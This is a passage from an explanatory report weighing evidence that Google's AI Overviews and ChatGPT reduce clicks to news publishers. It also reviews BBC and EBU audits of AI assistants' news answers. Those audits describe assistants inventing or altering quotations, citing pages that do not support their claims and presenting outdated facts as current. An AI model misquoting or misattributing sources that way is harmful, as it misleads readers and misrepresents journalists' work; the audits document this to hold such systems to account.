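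This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison because the two groups of terms had almost the same click-through rate before AI Overviews arrived. But it assumes the rates would otherwise have kept moving together, and Google may have changed other things on one group's results pages. The terms were also not specifically about news.

Law's table also shows that clicks on the top result roughly halved even where no AI Overview appeared. On search terms that did get one, the click rate fell by 5.7 percentage points in two years, but under Law's own assumption, about 3.5 of those points would have been lost without AI Overviews. Law blames other features that answer questions on the results page, such as the short extracts called featured snippets. Solis, a search consultant who studied searches for products such as headphones and jeans, suggests that advertisements may also be responsible.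 AI Overviews could also have an indirect effect if people get used to finding answers on Google's page and become less inclined to click on anything.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive found a similar general decline among its clients. In the third quarter of 2025, the click-through rate on unpaid results was 65% lower than a year earlier when an AI Overview appeared without citing the client, and 49% lower when it cited the client. But the rate also fell by 46% when no AI Overview appeared (Seer Interactive, 2026). If that 46% drop would have happened anyway, then by Law's method AI Overviews reduced the rate by about 36% when they did not cite the client and by only 6% when they did.

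However, Seer Interactive's next study, *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), pointed the other way. It covers 53 brands and 5.47 million queries. Where no AI Overview appeared, the click-through rate rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026. Where one appeared, the rate dropped to 1.3% in December 2025 and then recovered to 2.4% within two months. Seer's best guess is that the rate rose for queries without AI Overviews because of a selection effect, in which AI Overviews take over the questions with quick answers and leave more of the searches where people want to visit a site. This doesn't fit Seer's method very well, because the agency classified each query once, by whether it had an AI Overview in the most recent check, and applied that label to all the earlier months. The group without AI Overviews therefore contained the same queries throughout and could not have lost its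 least-clicked members.

### The Authoritas estimate in the complaint to the CMA

On 30 June 2025, the legal campaign group Foxglove, the Independent Publishers Alliance and the Movement for an Open Web complained to the CMA and the European Union about AI Overviews. Foxglove's *Google's Interference with Freedom of Speech and Consumer Access to News* (2025) asked for urgent measures to stop Google using publishers' work in AI Overviews unless publishers could opt out. The complainants attached a study by Authoritas, the search-tracking firm that also supplied the Daily Mail's figures.

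Authoritas looked up 3,500 search terms based on stories that British publishers ran between 16 and 22 April 2025. About 12% triggered an AI Overview. Brooker (2025) reported in *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* that publishers' click-through rates on those searches were 47.5% lower on desktop and 37.7% lower on mobile.

These percentages are estimates, because Authoritas could see where links appeared on the page for its 3,500 search terms but not how many people clicked on them. It said it had to rely on generally accepted industry principles, such as the assumption that links near the top get more clicks. For searches about current stories, an AI Overview pushed the top ordinary result down by an average of 392 pixels, about a third of a desktop screen. A similar 2024 investigation by Press Gazette treated a lower place on the page as equivalent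 to a lower ranking.

The study's most quoted figure is that a site ranked first could lose 79% of its traffic from a query if its link appeared below an AI Overview. This figure seems to come from the same kind of calculation. With invented numbers, if the top link normally gets 28% of the clicks and an AI Overview pushes it down to where a link normally gets 6%, it loses 79% of its clicks. A calculation like this assumes that people treat the displaced link as they treat an ordinary link further down, and cannot show whether they do.

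Google told the Guardian that the study was "inaccurate and based on flawed assumptions and analysis". It said Authoritas had used outdated estimates and searches that did not represent all those that bring readers to news sites. The objection to the estimates is reasonable, but publishers would not need them if Google gave them the data. The Guardian reported that senior news executives say Google has repeatedly refused to do so. Authoritas also said private research using its clients' actual click data had found considerably lower click-through rates when an AI Overview appeared. That research compared different searches, so the selection effect applies to it.

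The complainants made the estimate sound larger than it was. Foxglove, which commissioned the study, announced that Google was "pinching 79% of traffic from real journalists". Authoritas's figure applies only to a site that ranks first in a search with an AI Overview. If all 3,500 terms were equally popular, a 47.5% loss on 12.2% of them would reduce publishers' desktop clicks by about 6%.

### How often AI Overviews appear

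Estimates of the trigger rate vary widely. The table includes figures from Sistrix, another seller of search software, which Foxglove cited in its complaint.

| Who measured it | Searches or terms | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press Gazette | News queries, United States | May 2024 | nearly 25% |
| Sistrix | Mobile search terms, Britain | November 2024 | 3% |
| Sistrix | The same | March 2025 | 18% |
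| Pew Research Center | All Google searches by its panel | March 2025 | 18% |
| Authoritas | Current news stories, Britain | April 2025 | 12.5% |
| Authoritas | News stories from May 2024 or earlier | April 2025 | 30.3% |
| Similarweb | Mail Online's 100 leading terms | May 2025 | 32% |
| Similarweb | New York Times' 100 leading terms, United States | May 2025 | 6% |
| Seer Interactive | Informational queries relevant to its clients | Early 2026 | 36% |
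| Scrunch | News searches | February 2026 | about 17% |
| Scrunch | News searches | June 2026 | over 40% |

Part of the variation reflects real growth in how often AI summaries appear. Tobitt (2025), in *Major UK publishers have seen Google search visibility drop*, reported that publishers' search terms became 3.5 times as likely to trigger an AI Overview between March and June 2025. In Scrunch's panel, the rate more than doubled in four months, so any 2025 figure for news is probably out of date.

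AI Overviews also appear more often for some types of search than others. Seer found them on 36% of informational queries but only 5% of transactional ones, where people want to buy or do something. In the Authoritas study, half of the search terms about health and horoscopes triggered one. Google has said that it aims not to show AI Overviews for "hard news". Foxglove called that statement "wholly untrue" because 25 of the 200 terms about current stories had triggered one. But Google stated only an aim, and some current stories, such as one about a celebrity's holiday, aren't hard news. The higher rate for old stories fits the Daily Mail's observation that AI Overviews tend to appear once a story stops trending.

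Researchers also define news differently. Scrunch's news searches include weather forecasts and market prices, which triggered AI Overviews on 59% and 39% of searches. The rate was 14% for elections and 23% for wars and geopolitics. A sample with more weather searches and fewer election searches would have a higher overall rate even if Google changed nothing.

Another difference is that Sistrix and Authoritas counted search terms, while Pew and Scrunch counted searches. Ahrefs found in 2024 that terms with an AI Overview averaged 150 searches a month, while those without one averaged 193 times as many, according to PPC Land's *Google's AI Overviews cut organic clicks by 34.5% despite company claims* (2025). For one average term of each kind, an AI Overview would appear for 50% of terms but only about 0.5% of searches (150 of roughly 29,100). The number of searches is more relevant to a publisher's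 traffic.

If AI Overviews now appear on 40% of news searches, publishers' losses depend heavily on which of Scrunch's two differences is closer to the real effect. If AI Overviews reduce the click-through rate on those searches by 10 points, from 30% to 20%, publishers lose about 13% of their clicks from news searches. If they reduce it by 2 points, publishers lose about 3%.

### Searches that end without a click

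Some researchers avoid the problem of comparing two groups by measuring how often Google searches of any kind end without a click. The latest figures come from SparkToro, which sells audience-research software, and use Similarweb's panel. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) put the share at 68% in the United States between January and April 2026, up from about 60% in 2024. In Britain it was 69.5%, the highest of the six countries SparkToro compared. In 43.1% of British searches the session ended, and in 26.4% the person searched again.

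SparkToro counts a visit to another Google property, such as YouTube or Maps, as a click. For every 1,000 British searches, 232 clicks went to the open web, including clicks on ads, so about 77% of searches led to no outside website. The true share may be higher because the panel excludes searches in Google's mobile app.

SparkToro says AI Overviews "almost certainly" drove the increase in zero-click searches since 2024, but its own figures suggest they can explain only part of it. AI Overviews appear on a little over 20% of searches, and SparkToro puts the loss of clicks on those searches at nearly 60%. Since 40% of all searches led to a click in 2024, that loss would lower the share by roughly 5 percentage points, while zero-click searches rose by 7.5 points. The selection effect would make AI Overviews' share of the increase smaller. AI Mode accounted for only 0.34% of searches, so it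 can hardly have contributed. The rise itself is also uncertain, because the 2024 figure came from a different panel, run by Datos.

A comparison within one panel shows a slower change. In *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior*, Dombrowski (2026) used Datos records from October 2024 to December 2025 and found that the zero-click share rose by about 2.6 points, almost all of it from fewer clicks on unpaid results. The average share was 47%, far below SparkToro's, but 94.5% of the panel was on desktop computers. In Britain, 65% of mobile searches ended without a click, compared with 46% on desktop, so two accurate studies can differ by almost 20 points just because one includes more phones.

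Similarweb found that the zero-click share of news searches rose from 56% in May 2024, when AI Overviews launched in the United States, to almost 69% a year later. At the 100 largest news sites, the average rose only from 50.5% to 52.7%. Tobitt suggested that people may be more willing to click through to names they know and trust, which would favor SPUR's founders over smaller publishers.

Someone who ends a search without clicking may still visit a publisher later by another route. Scrunch found something similar with AI assistants. People in its panel were 20.5 percentage points more likely to visit a news site in the week after discussing the news with an assistant than in the week after a conversation about something else. Only 1.1% of those visits came through a link in an AI answer and about three-quarters were direct, so publishers that count only referrals from chatbots would miss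 nearly all of them. The assistant may not have caused the visits, since people who ask a chatbot about an election are presumably already following it.

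## Experiments and natural experiments on lost clicks

Researchers can avoid the selection effect by randomly dividing people into two groups and hiding AI Overviews from one. Both groups should make much the same searches, so a large difference in clicks must come from the summaries. Google controls the results page, so outsiders have to run such tests with software on volunteers' computers. The alternative is a natural experiment, in which an event, such as a launch in one country before others, changes what one group sees but not what a similar group sees.

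### Hiding AI Overviews at random

In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen, of the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, began recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to live in the United States, search mainly with Google and use Chrome as their only browser on a desktop computer. PPC Land reported that 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 ended up in the study. The researchers excluded 19 people who rate search results for Google, because they don't search like ordinary users.

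Each participant installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for the 396 people in the control group. For another 374, it deleted AI Overviews as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. It also recorded when it had deleted an AI Overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in the first two groups. At the end, more than 95% of the people in those two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

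The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and the April draft of the study gives these results:

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an AI Overview** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **All other searches** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

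When AI Overviews appeared, they reduced organic clicks by 38% and made searches a third more likely to end without a click. The lower half of the table is a placebo test, covering pages where the extension changed nothing. The two groups should have behaved alike there, and the small differences between them are within the range of chance. If people in the second group had been more inclined to click in general, they would have clicked more on these searches too.

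The table also shows that the selection effect was small for clicks overall. With the summaries hidden, searches that trigger AI Overviews drew 0.61 clicks, almost as many as the 0.66 on other searches, so Google was not, on the whole, putting AI Overviews on searches that would have drawn few clicks anyway. Pew's method of comparing searches with and without an AI Overview, applied to the control group alone, gives 40% fewer clicks (0.38 against 0.63), which is very close to the true effect. The difference in Pew's own data was similar, at 47% for clicks on ordinary results alone, or 40% with links inside the summaries included. But these figures cover websites of all kinds, and the selection effect could still be large for visits to news sites, since weather and sports searches differ so much in how often they lead to one.

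A revision in June hardly changed the results. Agarwal and Sen now put the fall in organic clicks at 39.8% and the rise in zero-click searches at 34.5%. They registered their plans in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) before collecting any data, which makes it harder to choose the most striking outcomes afterwards. They recruited fewer than the roughly 1,500 participants they had hoped for, but they had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks, so the shortfall matters little for the main result. It matters more for rare events such as clicks on ads, which did not change, though the researchers say they could have missed a small effect.

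AI Overviews seem to reduce clicks mainly when they appear above the ordinary results. More than 80% of them appeared there, and on those searches hiding them raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60. When an AI Overview appeared further down, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 without). But Google chooses where to put each summary, so the two sets of searches may differ in other ways. Only an experiment that placed the summaries at random would show whether moving them down the page would restore the lost clicks.

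The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. With an AI Overview at the top of the page, it got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23, a fall of 48%. Law's estimate for the top result was fairly close, at 58%, although it came from Ahrefs' comparison of 2023 with 2025, which did not use random assignment.

Hiding the summaries had much the same effect on men and women. It added about 0.3 clicks per search for people above the median age of 37 and 0.18 for the younger half, which suggests that older people relied on the summaries more. The effect was also larger for people who were comfortable with AI tools. Both differences are only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested five such splits, so either could be due to chance.

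The experiment also tests Google's claim that the clicks people still make are of higher quality. If AI Overviews mostly remove visits that would have ended at once, the remaining visits in the control group, which saw the summaries, should look better on average than those in the group without them. According to PPC Land, the June revision compares whether people pressed the back button to return to the results, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the groups. AI Overviews removed about four in ten clicks, so if nearly all of those visits would have ended at once, the difference would have been hard to miss. The comparison doesn't cover whether visitors later come back or subscribe, which matters most to a newspaper with a paywall.

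People were also just as happy with Google when the summaries were gone. Both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews divert traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. The results support that conclusion, but the survey was not a sensitive measure. It asked about Google in general, after two weeks in which most people hadn't noticed that anything was missing. Someone who saves 20 seconds looking up a train timetable has benefited, even if it doesn't change how they rate Google two weeks later.

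A second experiment, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa, 2026), reached the same two conclusions. Agreement between two separate teams makes it less likely that either result is a fluke.

The results for the AI Mode group are much less reliable. Its members made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group across all searches, and 70% of their searches ended without a click, compared with 60%. But many of them left the study, either by uninstalling the extension or by installing a different one that makes Google show plain web links. Those who remained probably liked AI answers more than those who left, and may have clicked less for that reason, which would exaggerate the effect.

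The researchers' method of counting searches has the opposite effect. They treated a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many follow-up questions it contained, which tends to raise the number of clicks per search. They also sent people to AI Mode for every search, including searches for a particular site, whereas ordinary users can choose when to open it. Even the people who stayed in this group rated their satisfaction at 2.9, compared with 4.0 in the control group. Agarwal and Sen expected many people to leave the AI Mode group, and they treat its results as exploratory.

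### From the loss per search to the total loss

AI Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches in the experiment, so the 38% fall in clicks on those searches reduces publishers' total clicks by about 15%. Of 1,000 searches, the 420 with an AI Overview bring 160 clicks instead of 256. The other 580 bring about 377 clicks either way, at roughly 0.65 each, so the total falls from 633 to 537. Multiplying the two percentages gives 16%, which is slightly too high because the affected searches would have drawn slightly fewer clicks than the others anyway.

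Adding up each person's clicks gives a similar answer. Control group members who stayed for the full two weeks averaged about 51 organic clicks. Hiding AI Overviews added 7.6 clicks per person on the affected searches, so the summaries removed about 13% of the clicks people would otherwise have made.

This second calculation also includes any change in how often people search. If AI Overviews made people search more, as Google suggests, the extra searches could make up for some of the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen found no such change, but their estimate is imprecise. People in the control group made 98 searches each, and the difference between the groups had a margin of error of about 17 searches either way.

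The total loss depends heavily on the trigger rate. The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 searches at other trigger rates, using the clicks per search from the experiment.

| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Where the share comes from | Loss of all organic clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Daily Mail's non-branded terms on British phones, February 2026 | 4% |
| 18% | Pew's panel, March 2025 | 6% |
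| 42% | Agarwal and Sen's participants, early 2026 | 15% |
| 83% | Ahrefs' crawl of American desktop results, September 2026 | 31% |

The 83% figure from Search Engine Journal (2026) is a share of search terms, so the share of actual searches with an AI Overview may be lower.

Applying these results to news means assuming that AI Overviews remove the same share of clicks from news searches as from searches in general. Agarwal and Sen give no separate result for news sites. Scrunch's figures give some reason to doubt the assumption, since the difference almost disappeared when the company compared the same news queries with and without an AI Overview. That comparison was not an experiment and may have missed a larger effect, but it covered news searches specifically.

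PPC Land reported a clear effect only for informational searches, which made up 71% of the sample. Hiding the summaries added 0.26 clicks to each of these searches. For navigational searches, where people want a particular site, and for transactional searches, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but the sample included far fewer of them.

This gives some support to the assumption that AI Overviews do not affect branded searches. On that assumption, the Daily Mail's figure of 89% fewer clicks implied a loss of about 5% of its search visits, and the experiment's figure of 38% implies a loss of about 2%. However, branded searches may not remain unaffected. Search Engine Journal reported that Chris Long, co-founder of Nectiv, checked 100 large brands in September 2026 and found AI Overviews for 93 of them. He did not publish the full list.

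Another assumption is that other people on other devices behave the same way. The participants were Americans who take paid surveys, and they used desktop computers. SPUR's founders are British, and many of their readers search on phones. A summary fills more of the screen on a phone, so the loss per search could easily be larger.

Two weeks is also a short time to change a habit. By January 2026, Google had been showing AI Overviews in the United States for more than a year and a half. People who have learned to expect an answer on the results page may scroll and click less even when an extension hides the summary. If so, the experiment understates how much AI Overviews have changed people's behaviour since launch.

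### Comparing English Wikipedia with other languages

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States several months before it introduced them elsewhere. Americans mostly read Wikipedia in English, so if the summaries reduce visits, traffic to English articles should have fallen more than traffic to the same articles in other languages. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) tests this with a method called difference-in-differences. It estimates the effect of AI Overviews by taking the change in English traffic after the launch and subtracting the change in the comparison languages over the same period.

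The February draft covered 52,262 English articles that also existed in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese or Portuguese. It used daily page views from October 2023 to August 2024 and dated the start of the change to 22 March 2024, when Google began testing AI Overviews on ordinary American searches. The estimated loss was about 15% of English page views. The relative decline was largest for articles on culture and much smaller for those on science and technology.

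The method relies on the parallel trends assumption that traffic in all the languages would have moved together if Google had not launched AI Overviews. In the February draft, this meant that an English article would have lost the same *number* of daily views as its counterparts. But the draft's averages show that English articles had many more views to lose.

| Language | Daily views per article before 22 March 2024 | Daily views afterwards | Change |
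|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −17% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | −9% |
| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | −10% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | −27% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | −38% |

English articles lost an average of 242 views a day and Hindi ones lost 45, but Hindi and Indonesian articles lost a larger percentage of their views than English ones, even though Google had not yet launched AI Overviews in India or Indonesia. The 15% estimate therefore depends on whether traffic is expected to fall by equal numbers or equal percentages, and equal percentages seems the more natural assumption for editions of such different sizes.

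Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan later revised the study and adopted that assumption. They also switched from all page views to monthly visits from search engines, which are closer to what publishers complain about, and compared about 500,000 English articles with their German and French versions. The estimated loss is now 5.45% in the German comparison and 4.82% in the French one, replacing the earlier figure of 15%.

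The revised estimate is better supported, since two comparisons gave nearly the same answer. When the researchers tested a false launch date of March 2024, they found no significant drop, so English traffic had probably not started to fall behind before AI Overviews arrived. But the estimate assumes that traffic in the different languages would have followed parallel trends without AI Overviews. If the languages drifted apart after the launch for reasons unrelated to AI, by more than about 40% of the largest such change before it, the loss would no longer be statistically distinguishable from zero. A comparison with Japanese Wikipedia over a shorter period gave a loss of 16.5%, but the researchers take this only as support for the direction of the effect, because its readership is very different.

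A loss of about 5% is compatible with a loss of nearly 40% per affected search. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and Google showed AI Overviews on only some American searches. As a hypothetical example, if half of the search visits came from the United States and AI Overviews appeared on a quarter of those searches, a 40% loss on each affected search would reduce the total by 5%.

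AI Overviews cite Wikipedia more often than almost any other site, so if links inside the summaries help any site, they should have helped Wikipedia. They evidently did not bring in enough visits to make up for the loss. Agarwal and Sen, in their account of the revision, also report that such links produced only about 8% of all clicks in their experiment. But an encyclopaedia is much more like a newspaper's evergreen articles than its breaking news, and the Wikipedia study can't show what happened to breaking news.

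### What ChatGPT does to searching

Someone who asks ChatGPT a question may never see Google's results page. To study this, researchers use clickstream data, which record the web addresses people visit and in what order. In *Answering Without Referring*, Shi, Zhu and Gu (2026) analysed clickstream data from Comscore, a company that measures online audiences. The data covered American households with desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025.

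Of 409,133 sessions with ChatGPT, 5.4% led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT followed no links from it in ten months. In total, Google sent about 187 times as many visits to outside websites as ChatGPT did, partly because people used Google far more.

The gap might exist because people ask ChatGPT the kinds of questions that don't require a website. The researchers could not see the questions, but when they compared the two services within the same household and week, the gap was still 29 percentage points. It also remained when they compared sessions with similar surrounding browsing, such as visits to reference sites. Different tasks are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, although other browsing is only a rough guide to what someone asked.

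ChatGPT sends visitors to a different mix of sites than Google does. A larger share of its visits went to reference works, software tools, academic research and technical sites, and a much smaller share went to social media. The share going to advertising-funded sites was 27.5 percentage points smaller than Google's, while subscription sites and public or non-profit sites received larger shares. That mix is better for a publisher like the FT or the BBC than for an advertising-funded tabloid, but ChatGPT sends very few visits in total.

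Visits from ChatGPT were also spread over more sites than those from Google. On a standard index, Google's were about three and a half times as concentrated, because so many went to giants such as Reddit and Amazon. Shi and colleagues note that Gholami and colleagues, who studied a similar question, also found that referrals from chatbots were no more concentrated than those from traditional search. A small publisher might take some comfort from this, although the wider spread came from different households going to different sites, and individual households did not spread their visits more widely when they used ChatGPT.

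An earlier version of the study, from July, also looked at sites that block AI companies' crawlers. PPC Land reported that 79% of the 3,844 sites checked blocked at least one major AI crawler, and that these sites averaged 6.5 visits from ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 for the others. Many of them may have blocked only the crawlers that collect training data, which are separate from the systems that fetch pages for an answer. Well-known sites may also be more likely both to block crawlers and to attract visitors, so the comparison doesn't show that blocking is harmless.

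ChatGPT's effect on the number of ordinary searches is harder to establish. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to paying subscribers in October 2024, to free users with an account in December, and to everyone in February 2025. Households could not choose these dates, so they are useful for a natural experiment. In the July version, households that gained access made 9.4% fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo than households that had used neither ChatGPT nor its competitor Claude. Visits from search engines to news sites fell by 13.4%.

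These figures are no longer the study's main results, because households that have never tried a chatbot may differ from ChatGPT users in many ways. For a closer match, Shi and colleagues now compare 945 households that were using ChatGPT without an account before February 2025 with 429 that were using Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. After the February expansion, the first group used ChatGPT more, but the average change in ordinary searches was zero.

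The new result does not refute the July version's estimate of 3.1 fewer searches per household per week, which lies within the new margin of error of about 3.7 searches in either direction. Households that had not searched much to begin with made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of about a third. The 13.4% loss for news sites comes from the comparison that the researchers have since replaced, so it is weak evidence that ChatGPT is taking search visits away from newspapers.

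Shi and colleagues also followed 1,008 households from the week they began to use ChatGPT regularly, and compared them with households that would do so later. Ordinary searches at first rose by about nine a week. They then declined, and after 20 to 30 weeks they were about 14 a week (39%) below the expected level. Padilla and colleagues had found a similar gradual decline among people who took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023. But people choose when to start using a chatbot, so the pattern may have another cause. For example, someone who begins looking for a job may use both ChatGPT and Google heavily for a month or two and then search less once they find one, even if ChatGPT has no effect on their searching.

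### The Washington Post's test on its own site

A publisher that puts AI answers on its own site can keep readers who are satisfied with those answers. Before launching Ask The Post AI, the Washington Post tested it on people who used the search box on its website. The experiment ran for 38 days from 1 October 2024 and included 37,561 readers. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the 10,922 readers who saw AI answers with the 26,639 who saw only the usual list of articles. The answers appeared above the same list and linked to as many as five of the newspaper's articles.

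Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search when they saw an AI answer, a substitution effect about half as large as the one Agarwal and Sen found. But these readers also searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall than the other group (1.29 × 0.82 ≈ 1.06).

Readers clicked the links inside the answers much more often than people clicked those in AI Overviews. The share of searches that led readers to open an article from the ordinary list fell by 21 percentage points, but the share that led them to open a cited article rose by 14 points. Another 11% of searches led to a further search instead of an article. Readers left the site after about 21% of searches, with or without an AI answer, so the answers did not make them leave sooner.

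Lee and colleagues also report that readers consumed 82% more information in total, but this figure counts the AI answer as consumed once it appears on the page, whether or not anyone reads it to the end.

The extra searches explain why a publisher may benefit from AI answers on its own site and lose from the same kind of answer on Google's. At the Post, every follow-up question kept the reader on the newspaper's site, and every link led to one of its own articles. When people ask Google a follow-up question, they stay on Google's site, and any link in the next answer may lead to a competitor. Lee and colleagues make this point and don't claim that their result would hold for AI Overviews. Their participants were also already on the Post's site when they searched, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI answers would help a newspaper attract new readers.

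## Newsroom audits of AI assistants' answers about the news

Publishers' second complaint is that AI answers misreport their journalism. The best-known evidence comes from newsroom audits, in which journalists ask AI assistants about the news and mark the answers. The BBC published one in February 2025 and a much larger one in October with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters. The journalists found at least one serious fault in 51% of the answers in the BBC's audit and 45% in the joint study. These faults included poor sourcing, missing context and opinions presented as facts, as well as factual errors, so neither figure is the share of answers that were false.

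### The BBC's first audit

On 5 and 6 December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It based the questions, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?" and "Is vaping bad for you?", on topics people had searched for on Google over the previous year. It favoured questions people would ask to understand a subject over requests for a single fact. Each prompt began with an instruction to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website, so it lifted the blocks for the test and restored them afterwards.

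Forty-five BBC journalists marked 362 answers on subjects they covered. Many answers cited articles by the journalist marking them. The BBC removed the assistants' names and shuffled the order, so the journalists did not know which assistant had produced each answer. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and four other criteria, choosing from "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know".

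They found a significant issue of some kind in 51% of answers and at least a minor one in 91%. In the results tables, which cover 323 of the answers, 31% had significant accuracy issues. Gemini had the highest rate, at 46%.

Of those 323 answers, 240 used BBC material, and these are the most relevant to the complaint about misreporting. The journalists found significant issues with how 52 of them (22%) represented that material. The share ranged from 15% for ChatGPT to 34% for Gemini.

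The BBC's summary also gives two narrower figures, both of which may be slightly too high. The first is that 19% of answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors. The journalists counted 45 such errors in 240 answers, so the figure is right only if no answer contained more than one. The second is that 13% of quotations from BBC articles had been altered or were not in the article cited. There were eight such quotations, but the BBC divided them by 62, the number of *answers* that contained BBC quotations. Some answers probably contained several, so the share of faulty quotations was probably lower.

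The errors varied in seriousness. The family of the singer Liam Payne said they would remember his "kind, funny and brave soul", which Perplexity changed to "kind, loving, and brave soul". No newspaper should alter a quotation, but this change hardly misleads anyone. Copilot, however, suggested that Gisèle Pelicot, a French rape survivor, had uncovered the crimes against her because of her blackouts and memory loss. The BBC article it cited made clear that she learned of them when police showed her videos they had found on her husband's devices.

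Other errors came from old articles. Asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot correctly summarised a BBC page from 2022 and so described Nicola Sturgeon, who had since left office, as first minister. Press Gazette reported that Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, said the companies were "playing with fire" and listed the failure to separate current from archive material among the causes. Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, "but perhaps not as high as we found".

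### How the larger study defined a significant issue

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) extended the test to 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. All used the same 30 core questions, which came from real searches by their audiences. Each broadcaster put the questions to the same four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025, translating them where necessary. It also asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

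The Finnish broadcaster Yle took part in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of questions and 2,760 possible answers. Refusals, technical failures and absences among the journalists reduced that number to 2,709. Some broadcasters added questions about local or national news, but the main results exclude these. The study used the free versions of the assistants with their default settings, which meant GPT-4o for ChatGPT and 2.5 Flash for Gemini.

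Journalists at the broadcasters, 271 in all, marked the answers on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts are right, and whether direct quotations match the source and name the right speaker.
- **Sourcing:** whether the cited pages support the claims in the answer.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the reader can tell them apart, and whether the answer attributes opinions to the right people.
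- **Editorialisation:** whether the answer adds a value judgement that readers might take for the broadcaster's own.
- **Context:** whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the subject.

A fault counted as "significant issues" rather than "some issues" if it had a material effect. For accuracy, that meant it "could materially mislead the reader". The EBU also counted an answer as having a significant sourcing issue if it contained no link to a specific page, even if everything in it was true.

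An answer counted towards the 45% if it had a significant issue on any one criterion, so the total can be high even when the failure rate on each criterion is low. For example, if an assistant had a 10% chance of failing each of five criteria, and the failures were unrelated, 41% of its answers would have a significant issue.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), written for AI developers and newsrooms, divides the faults into 38 types. Some look identical to a reader but have different causes. For example, an assistant can accurately report an outdated article or misreport the right one. In an answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. This matched the CBC article from 2023 that it drew on, but Sweden joined in 2024. In an answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, Gemini wrote that American tariffs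 on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", although the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

### What the journalists found

The table gives the share of answers with a significant issue. The accuracy row leaves out misquotation, which has its own row.

| | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
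| Any significant issue | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Quotations (answers with direct quotations only) | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Editorialisation (answers using the broadcaster's material only) | 6% | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |

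The EBU's combined measure of factual accuracy and quotations found significant accuracy issues in 20% of all answers. Including minor faults, 81% of answers had some kind of issue.

Sourcing problems account for most of Gemini's 76%. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to Radio France" followed by a link to a different outlet or no link. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of answers. Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors, but counting misquotations as well put it level with the others, which all fell between 18% and 22%. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant issue drops from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing issue drops from 31% to 18%.

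The most relevant result for publishers is that 15% of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's material misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy or misquotation. For example, when the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the answer included two quotations that were not in the cited articles and a third that changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

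The assistants had the most trouble with stories that involved changing facts, complicated sequences of events or disputed opinions. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar, but only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

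### Four errors and how they counted

In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. This is clearly an accuracy error, since the question asked only who the pope was. ChatGPT's answer to Yle also had a sourcing fault, because it cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, which has no information about the pope. Although that answer had faults on two criteria, it counts only once in the 45%.

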